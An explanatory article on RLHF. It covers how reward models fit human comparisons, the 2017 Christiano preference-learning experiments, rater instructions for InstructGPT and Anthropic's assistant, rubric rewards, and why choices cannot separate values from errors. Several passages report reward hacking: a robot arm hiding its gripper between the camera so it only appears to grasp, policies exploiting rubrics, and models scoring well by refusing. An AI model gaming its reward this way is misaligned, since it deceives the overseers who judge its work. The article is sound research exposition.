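# What Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences Measure, and How They Differ from Environment-Defined Rewards

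## Background: rewards, reward models and how they are used in training

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on records of people choosing between two outputs. The network gives each new output a single number as a score, and developers then train a second system, usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to produce outputs that score as high as possible. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most of its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error.

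### States, actions, rewards and returns

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* begins with the example of a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature it reads at any moment is the *state*, and switching the heater on or off is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on below 70 degrees and off otherwise.

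The *reward function* drives that change. It is a rule that assigns a number to each step, and the agent's training aims at a high total. Suppose the designer awards 1 for every minute the room stays within a degree of 70 and 0 for every other minute. The total over a run is the *return*. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value. With γ at 0.9, a room that is too cold for two minutes and then right for two earns 0 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54. A policy that warms the room one minute sooner earns 2.44. Chance also plays a part (somebody opens a window), so the aim is the highest return on average:

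$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, T is the length of the run, and E is the average over runs.

In this example the environment supplies the reward. A fixed rule in the task converts the thermometer reading into a reward, and the same state and action always earn the same amount. Lambert writes that in standard reinforcement learning, the agent's designer treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) assume for most of the theory in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the learner knows the full reward function before it begins, though they add that this assumption can be relaxed. Somebody still had to choose 70 degrees and decide to ignore the heating bill, but once that person has written the rule,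 scoring a run takes no further judgement.

### When a person has to judge

Many tasks have no direct measure of how good an output is. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. One poem is in rhymed couplets, while the other rhymes more loosely and includes the old line about a goldfish's three-second memory. It is easy to check an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?", but hard to imagine a rule that would identify the better poem. A person can still choose between them. A recorded judgement that one of two outputs is better is called a *preference comparison*, and the person who makes it is a *rater* (also called an annotator, labeler or contractor in papers).

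Human raters are hard to use directly as a reward function because they are slow and expensive, and a training run needs scores for far more outputs than they could read. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues trained a network to give scores in their place in 2017 experiments. People are also less consistent than the thermometer rule. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a given state and action is supposed to be a fixed number, but human preferences, as Lambert puts it, "constantly drift".

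With language models, other parts of the set-up change along with the source of the reward.

| | Thermostat | Language model under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room's temperature | A prompt from a dataset |
| Action | Heater on or off, minute by minute | One whole answer |
| What follows an action | The room warms or cools | Usually nothing; the episode is over |
| Reward | A written rule, applied at every step | A reward model's score, once per answer |
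| Return | The discounted sum of rewards | That one score |
| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained model that already writes fluently |

Developers can model a long conversation as several steps, but they usually treat it as one. The last row matters more than it may seem to, because a pretrained language model can lose much of what it learned in pretraining if further training moves it too far from its starting point, a risk that doesn't apply to a thermostat.

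### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text from the web, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe Lambert treats as the foundation of modern RLHF.

Next, the developer collects comparisons by giving the model a prompt x, sampling two answers, and asking a rater which is better. The record of each comparison contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason for the choice or how strong the preference was.

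The developer then fits the reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). In InstructGPT, this network started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

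In the last step, the language model acts as the policy. It writes answers to prompts (31,000 prompts for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues call offline RLHF, no rater reads any of these answers. In the online version, the developer keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and refitting the reward model.

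The quantity that the last stage maximises is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt x comes from a collection of prompts ρ. The policy π assigns a probability to every possible answer, and y is an answer sampled according to those probabilities. So the first term is the average score the reward model gives the policy's answers.

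The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, written π with the subscript "ref". This is usually the fine-tuned model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, even where moving further would raise the score. Lambert's reason for the penalty is that the starting model already has many abilities, and optimising the score alone tends to overshoot.

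For any given reward model this objective has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues write out:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(r,x)}$$

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model reweighted towards high scores. If the reference model is equally likely to write either of two goldfish poems, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher, then with β at 1 the trained policy chooses the higher-scoring poem over the other about 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to one. Multiplying every score by ten would have the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, so training depends on the size of the gap between two scores as well as their order. The size of that gap is hard to estimate from data in which raters only said which of two answers was better.

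Developers can also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, substitute that expression into the loss used to fit the reward model, and train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO still relies on the same comparisons and the Bradley-Terry assumption. It is much simpler to run, although Lambert finds that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out".

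### Wants, choices and predictions

The score r(x, y) predicts what raters would choose, which may differ from what the user wants. Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for the goldfish poem to read to a class of six-year-olds. She wants a poem the children will enjoy, and she may not know whether she has one until she reads it aloud. The rater was a paid worker who had the developer's instructions, saw two poems and clicked on the one in couplets. The reward model predicts which poem such workers would click on, even for poems no worker has seen.

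Raters' choices can differ from what the teacher wants, for example because the raters are in a hurry or the instructions stress something the teacher does not care about. Lambert points to research showing that the way options are displayed influences what people prefer, and to raters whose preferences shift over a long series of examples that training treats as independent. The reward model's predictions can also differ from the raters' choices. If raters mostly picked couplets, the model may learn to score couplets highly even when the user asked for free verse, though the raters would have marked them down in that case.

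More comparisons of the same kind bring a reward model's predictions closer to raters' choices, but they do very little to narrow the gap between what raters choose and what they want, because the extra data are only more choices. The standard notation makes this easy to miss. Chen and colleagues, following common usage, write r* for the "ground truth reward function" that the network is trained to recover. In the mathematics, however, r* is only the set of scores that generates the raters' choices, so a perfect estimate of it would describe perfectly how raters choose.

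The score is therefore a *proxy*, a measured quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended. It can also happen when the reward is a written rule. If the thermostat's sensor is beside the heater, a policy can keep the sensor at the target of 70 while the rest of the room stays cold.

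### Training signals in 2026

Developers now use several other reward signals alongside learned reward models. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, they often use *verifiable rewards*. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced by a correctness check, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. This has become the dominant approach for reasoning, according to *PaperGym* (2026), and Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that it trains its model's use of tools the same way. For open-ended work, many developers have turned to rubrics, which are written checklists for judging an answer. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on essay marking, each rubric item is marked as met or not met and carries a weight. Another language model usually does the marking,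 so the reward depends heavily on how good that model is, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. Rubrics are also vulnerable to reward hacking, and according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric within a few hundred training steps.

AI developers still use human comparisons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, alongside feedback from users and synthetic data from other models, but doesn't give how much each contributes. DeepSeek seems to have moved further from the classic design. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026),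 a researcher's notes on the company's technical report, describes the model under training as its own judge on tasks that are hard to verify, where RLHF would use a separate reward model. In its own model card, DeepSeek (2026) discloses only that it builds or annotates question-and-answer data "manually or automatically". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but describes such practices as "often only partially documented", so any estimate of how much a current model's training still relies on a network fitted to human choices is partly guesswork.

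## The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (June 2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that an agent could learn from a few hours of human choices without seeing a score. The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and raters compared short video clips of the agent's behaviour. The paper did not study language models, but developers later adapted its method for them.

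Christiano and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of task. In the first, a score already existed, such as the points in an Atari game. The researchers hid the points from the agent to see whether human choices could replace them, and after training they used the points to check how well the agent had done. In the second, they chose goals that had no score, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, and could judge the result only by watching video. They call these two kinds of evaluation quantitative and qualitative, and note that their method would be useful in practice when no score exists.

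### How the system works

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total reward, which comes from the reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a rater.
3. Another program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far (on Atari, the latest 3,000), and the agent's next rewards come from the refitted version.

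Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The rater could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a choice for each clip, and the program discarded every "can't tell" response. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair.

The team asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them on an absolute scale. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked better when human inconsistency was not a factor. A model fitted to each clip's exact total reward, supplied by a program, did much worse than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

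A rater judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step, and the sum of those scores stands for the clip. If the left clip's sum is R₁ and the right clip's is R₂, the predicted chance that the rater picks the left one is

$$\hat P(\text{left}) = 0.9\cdot\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}+0.05$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability. The other numbers come from an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Suppose the model scores every step of the left clip at 0.2 and every step of the right clip at 0.1. Over 25 steps the sums are 5 and 2.5, the fraction is 0.92, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the left clip is 88%. The prediction never goes above 95%, however large the gap. Without this adjustment, a gap of 8 would put the chance of the opposite choice at about 1 in 3,000, and a single mistaken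 choice could distort the fit. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later found mistakes in 5% to 10% of human labels, so the assumption, which implies a 5% error rate, was roughly right but slightly low.

The reward model is an *ensemble*, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system averages their outputs. To choose which clips to show the rater, it draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those on which the networks' predictions differ most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

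Finally, the system normalises the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward for every step would not change any comparison between clips of equal length, so the raters' choices cannot determine the zero point. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and fixed the standard deviation at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, so the raters had no influence on the overall size of the rewards either.

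The method needs little human time relative to the amount of training. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons between two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of them, about half a percent. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in wages, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Recovering a hidden score

For each task with a known score, the researchers trained separate agents on the true score, on human labels, and on *synthetic labels*. A program produces a synthetic label by adding up the true score in each of two clips and choosing the clip with the higher total. Agents trained on synthetic labels can be compared with those trained on the true score to show how much the method loses by learning from comparisons, and with those trained on human labels to show the effect of having people make the choices.

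The robot experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, even though those labels contain no information that the reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better *shaped*, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version, they add that the scale of the rewards or a training setting that encourages exploration might also explain the difference.

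Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk. There, human labels did considerably better. The researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The original reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. One possible reason is that a robot could make up for losing the bonus by moving fast enough, while raters were told to prefer the upright robot regardless of speed.

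The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach training on the true score, while on Breakout and Space Invaders the agent improved but never caught up. The 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of the game may be confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

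In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human feedback outperformed the one trained on the true score. The player has to overtake other cars, which an agent that steers at random hardly ever does. A3C, the algorithm the team used for Atari, therefore had great difficulty learning the game from its score, and training on synthetic labels derived from that score had the same problem. Human raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so their feedback rewarded the agent for partial progress.

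The Ant and Enduro results are limited evidence. Every human result is a single run, while the other curves average three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. The advantage of human labels on Enduro also depended on the algorithm. When Ibarz and colleagues switched from A3C to DQN, synthetic labels alone brought the agent to about 1,600 points, compared with zero for A3C. They also tested human labels on nine games, using agents that had first learned from human demonstrations, and human labels beat synthetic ones only on BeamRider.

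In the same study, contractors rating Pong and Breakout tried to help by giving priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar overall result on robot tasks, where training with human labels gave a slightly lower average than training with synthetic ones (75.5 compared with 78.6).

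### Hiding the score and changing it

Atari games display the score on the screen, and a network that takes the screen as input could learn to read it. To test whether human choices could replace the score, the researchers covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also blacked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because these could reveal the same information.

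The end of an episode also reveals information about the task. In the standard robot tasks, a run stops when the robot falls over. If most steps earn a positive reward, an agent that falls loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so it can learn to stay on its feet even if the rewards have nothing to do with balance. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. In the Atari games, they did not tell the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended.

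The researchers also removed a penalty from the robots' score. The standard tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces that a robot applies at its joints. A video does not show torque, so raters could not have penalised it, and two clips that looked identical could have had different scores. The researchers decided that a reward with this penalty represented human preferences over clips poorly.

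That was sensible for a test of the method, but it means the "true reward" in the robot results is a version of the score that the researchers edited to fit what a person can see. An engineer with a real robot might well care about torque, because large forces use energy and wear out joints. The reward model could not learn about torque from more comparisons of the same videos.

In one task, the agent exploited the same limit. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth, which solved that particular problem. This fix kept the goal and improved the raters' view, whereas the team had left torque invisible and removed it from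 the score.

### Instructions to the raters

The paper's appendix contains the full instructions for contractors. Contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and consider only events visible in the clip. A guide for each task specified what counted as better.

| Task | Instruction to raters |
|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Movement to the right comes first; if the clips are roughly equal, the higher robot wins |
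| Ant, a four-legged robot | Standing upright comes first, or failing that being as high as possible; if equal, faster movement to the right wins |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Keep the arm's tip close to a red dot; a middling distance throughout is better than near for a while and far for a while |
| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships is "good"; getting shot is "very bad" |
| Enduro | Pass as many cars as possible and don't let cars pass |
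| Enduro, "even mode" | Stay level with other cars; avoid passing them, and avoid letting them pass |

Contractors on the Atari tasks also had to play the game for five minutes before they began.

In these instructions, the researchers made judgments that raters could not have inferred from the videos alone. Someone watching Reacher could reasonably prefer an arm that touches the dot and then drifts away to one that hovers at a moderate distance. The researchers ruled out that preference, and so decided how raters should weigh good moments in a clip against bad ones. They also told Atari raters to ignore how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached. Raters were to treat a clip as average play if the agent had died before it began, but to treat a death on screen as "definitely bad".

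Enduro shows most clearly how much the labels depend on the instructions given to raters. Suppose one clip shows the car overtaking three others and a second shows it driving alongside one. A careful rater picks the first clip under the normal instruction and the second in even mode, although the game, the clips and the method of fitting the reward model are the same. Either set of labels can produce a reward model that predicts its raters' choices well. The two models describe different things that somebody might want from a driver, so neither is a better description of Enduro.

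*LEMUR* (2026) obtained the same effect with two people in one experiment. Short written instructions told one teacher to prefer fast running in a simulated cheetah and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 queries. An agent trained on the first teacher's choices took long, bounding strides, while one trained on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground.

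### When all the labels come at the start

In the main experiments, raters kept labelling new clips as the agent improved. The researchers also tried collecting every label at the beginning and then training the agent on the finished reward model, but the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

The labels in this experiment were synthetic, so rater error can't be the cause. Christiano and colleagues attribute the result to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. The early clips came from an untrained agent, and a beginner at Pong misses the ball often and seldom scores. A model fitted to such clips can learn that missing is bad, but it has few examples showing that winning a point is better than a long rally. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no labelled clip covers,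 and the model still has to predict a reward for each one. Leike and colleagues say that these predictions can be too high, in which case training steers the agent towards the situations the model overrates.

Continued labelling corrects this, because the next batch of clips includes the long rallies, and labellers prefer any clip that shows a point won over them. The correction works only while people keep labelling new clips. A reward model that worked well during one training run is known to work only on the behaviour that appeared in that run.

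McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this directly. They trained an agent and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using synthetic labels. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. When the first agent trained for longer between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but the new agent performed worse. They attribute this to the well-trained agent producing mostly good clips, which gives the reward model little training on the poor and middling behaviour that a new agent goes through as it learns. This is roughly the reverse of the Pong problem, where the labels covered only beginners' play.

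Their result also limits what the hidden-score experiments of 2017 can establish. Those experiments measured how many points the agent earned under the true score. An agent can earn many points even if its reward model matches the true score only along the path the agent happened to take. McKinney and colleagues argue that if the reward from a method like this can't train a new agent, the method really learns a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model is a useful aid in learning that policy.

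### Goals that have no score

Christiano and colleagues trained three behaviours for which the environment had no reward:

- The Hopper robot learned to do backflips, one after another, landing upright each time. This took 900 queries and less than an hour of human time.
- HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg, after 800 queries.
- The car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars for much of a run, after about 1,300 queries, although changes in the background confused it.

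OpenAI published a comparison with the ordinary way of doing this, which is to write a formula. Team members spent two hours on a reward for the backflip, and arrived at

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll}\times\big(1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backslide}\big)$$

Here backroll is the speed of backward rotation, effort is the sum of each joint's action times its velocity, and backslide is the speed of backward travel. The robot did flip, but the team found the result "a lot less elegant" than the version trained on human choices. Whoever wrote the formula had to choose how much each term counted, and gave height six times the weight of backslide. A rater makes a similar judgement when choosing between a high flip and one that travels further, but never has to put a number on it.

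The evidence for these results is weaker than for the Atari ones because it consists of videos. The researchers set the goals, supplied all the labels themselves and then judged whether the robot had done what they wanted. The backflips are easy to recognise and nobody seems to dispute them, so this matters little here. It would matter much more for a goal that people disagree about, or one where a bad result can look good.

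Partly for this reason, a lot of later research has concentrated on recovering known scores. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of standard tests for preference-based methods using only simulated raters. Real raters would have been too slow, and the agent could not have been measured against the reward function behind their choices, because nobody has access to it. Lee and colleagues made some of the simulated raters imperfect. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another puts more weight on the end of a clip. The two methods they tested did fairly well when all the labels were correct, but often did badly when some were wrong. Even the imperfect raters, though, are built from a true reward function, and their errors are departures from it.

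Errors are harder to define when a real person judges an open-ended goal. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) trained a drone to fly continuous loops, and compared a person's choices between pairs of clips with those implied by a hand-written reward for the same manoeuvre. Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where coin flips would have agreed on about half. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the hand-written reward, which they say misses much of what an observer values in acrobatic flying. This explanation has some support, since the policy trained on the person's choices flew the loop both in simulation and on a real drone. But the study had no independent measure of whether the person or the hand-written reward had picked the better clip in any of the 363 pairs on which they disagreed.

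## Why preference data need a normative input

Somebody has to decide that the choices of the person who judged the drone's loops count for more than the hand-written formula before anyone can use those choices as a standard for how the drone should fly. This decision is a *normative input*, a judgement about what ought to count as better. People have to supply it because nobody can derive it from the record of choices.

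Developers of language models make normative judgements when they collect comparisons, by deciding what to ask, whom to ask, which answers to show and which responses to discard. They also make them when they interpret the comparisons, because a rater's choices reflect both the rater's values and the rater's mistakes, and developers can't separate the two from the choices alone.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

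*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected its comparisons for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous, so OpenAI had to tell the contractors which mattered most. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

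The team had a practical reason for training on the ranking that put helpfulness first. Putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate, and the model might have learned to refuse innocent requests too, so the team left the problem for later. The finished model usually follows the user's instruction even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it writes more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. That is what one would expect if raters put helpfulness first, although Ouyang and colleagues say the exact effect of different instructions needs more study.

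The guidelines printed in the paper are those for the final evaluations. For most tasks, raters had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as loan applications or medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. So OpenAI had decided that a large gain in helpfulness justifies a small loss of truthfulness when the stakes are low, a judgment that a newspaper's fact-checker might reject.

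Instructions to raters can also have unintended effects. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges like this partly because they told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may then have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model learned to favour them too.

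The choice of prompts matters too. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several possible reasons. Ouyang and colleagues think it goes along with false premises because its training set contained few prompts that had them. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so the prompts over-represented what people connected to the company wanted to ask.

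### One pair of answers, two labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair of answers that shows how much depends on how criteria are ranked. The user asks how the US presidential election works.

- Answer A apologises for not knowing and suggests searching on Google.
- Answer B explains the Electoral College fluently over several paragraphs, but gives 270 as the total number of electors and 250 as the number needed to win. The real figures are 538 and 270.

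Suppose one group of raters must put helpfulness first and another must put truthfulness first. Most of the first group would probably pick B, because it at least explains how the system works, and most of the second would probably pick A, because it contains no false statement about elections. If nine in ten raters in each group choose this way, a reward model fitted to the first group scores B about 2.2 points above A (the natural logarithm of 9), and one fitted to the second scores B about 2.2 points below A. As with the two Enduro instructions, each model predicts its own raters well.

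OpenAI's evaluation guidelines would not fully determine which response to prefer either. B is much more helpful, so the exception applies if B's errors are slight and the topic is not high-stakes. A rater has to decide whether two wrong numbers are a slight error and whether an explanation of how to elect a president is high-stakes.

Anthropic's researchers wrote the pair to test honesty and labelled A as better, but their reward models scored B much higher. Bai and colleagues count this as a failure of honesty. They note that the models had been trained only on answers written by language models, which may be why B scored so well. The result is a failure by the researchers' standard, but a team that cared only about giving users some explanation could have used the same scores as evidence that training had worked.

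Comparison records normally omit the instruction, so a developer who pools data collected under different instructions gets contradictory labels that the data can't explain. If the two groups above contribute equal numbers of labels, the best-fitting gap between A and B is zero. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Specifying in advance what each preference was about helped prevent this.

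### Leaving the definition to raters

A developer that lets raters decide what "better" means, to avoid imposing its own standard, still has to choose the raters. Anthropic came fairly close to this approach in 2022, when Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define helpfulness or harmlessness, and mostly let their workers use their own intuitions. But they looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well.

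OpenAI instead tested candidate raters partly on how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. This screens out people who misunderstand the task, but also people who understand it and disagree with the researchers. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as their raters'.

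Anthropic also had to decide what to ask its workers. In one set of comparisons, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. The researchers did this to see how badly the model could behave. As a result, after the first turn, the data rarely showed what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. Models trained on the data could score well by refusing. They had little chance to learn what Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation", which means explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

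A reward model trained on only one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. The prompts differed as well as the instructions, so the instructions alone may not explain the result. Still, Anthropic had to decide how much each set should count. When the team increased the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest. Larger models can evidently learn both standards with less conflict, but the workers had no part in setting the weight.

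A reward-modelling algorithm will fit the choices of any group of raters under any instruction, so it cannot determine which group or instruction to use. Some researchers have presented this indifference to values as an advantage. A 2018 paper by Leike and others claims that reward modelling is agnostic about ethical paradigms, provided there is enough feedback, which is right about the algorithm. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes this claim and concludes that whoever builds an application has to state its ethics and explain whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

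### Written rubrics and discarded judgements

Written standards such as rubrics, or the constitution that Anthropic uses in training Claude, put more of these judgements on paper. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, describes a procedure that starts with the standard:

1. People with legal training write a rubric for each task, based on a reference answer, the task's requirements and background knowledge of the law.
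2. A program scores candidate answers when fixed rules can check them. Otherwise, a language model scores them against the rubric.
3. The preferred answer must outscore the rejected one by at least 10% and be in the top half of all candidates.
4. A person checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep only the pairs on which the person and the automatic score agree.

This makes the labels more stable, and a lawyer who objects to a label can look up the criterion behind it. But a human checker who thinks the automatic score picked the worse answer can only remove the pair, not reverse the preference.

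Other projects also discard a lot of data. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for judging outputs and then labelled the outputs against them. The team dropped 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and took care not to suggest that a more personalised answer was better. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements for reasons such as failed attention checks. They then tested reward models only on pairs in which someone had called one answer "much better", because people were less consistent about slight preferences. Removing careless answers is uncontroversial, but leaving out close calls changes what the test measures, since a model can do well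 on it even if it is bad at the comparisons people find hard.

### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

Better instructions and more raters would not remove the need to interpret the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a case much more favourable than any real dataset. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to work out the person's reward function R. People don't always do what is best by their own lights, so the observer also has to identify the *planner* p, which is the person's whole way of turning goals into actions, biases and blunders included. Together these produce the policy:

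$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer knows π but neither p nor R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line. Choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, and every R fits. Take a rater who always picks the longer of two answers:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
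| Longer answers | Picks the best option |
| Shorter answers | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Clicks on the longer answer regardless |

Each row predicts every click correctly. The observer in the theorem already knows the rater's clicks, so someone who has only a record of comparisons can't infer more than that observer can.

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, such as not knowing where their zero point lies. The table's uncertainty is much worse, because a model trained on the second row would do the opposite of what the first row calls for. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on a result by Everitt and others, show that whatever policy the observer adopts, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the policy's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

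Most of their paper explains why the natural response, choosing the simplest explanation, doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain the information in the policy, so its shortest program can't be much shorter than the policy's. The table's third row comes close to this minimum, because it consists of the policy plus a planner that follows it and ignores all goals. The second row is the first with two signs reversed, which takes only a few more characters of code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

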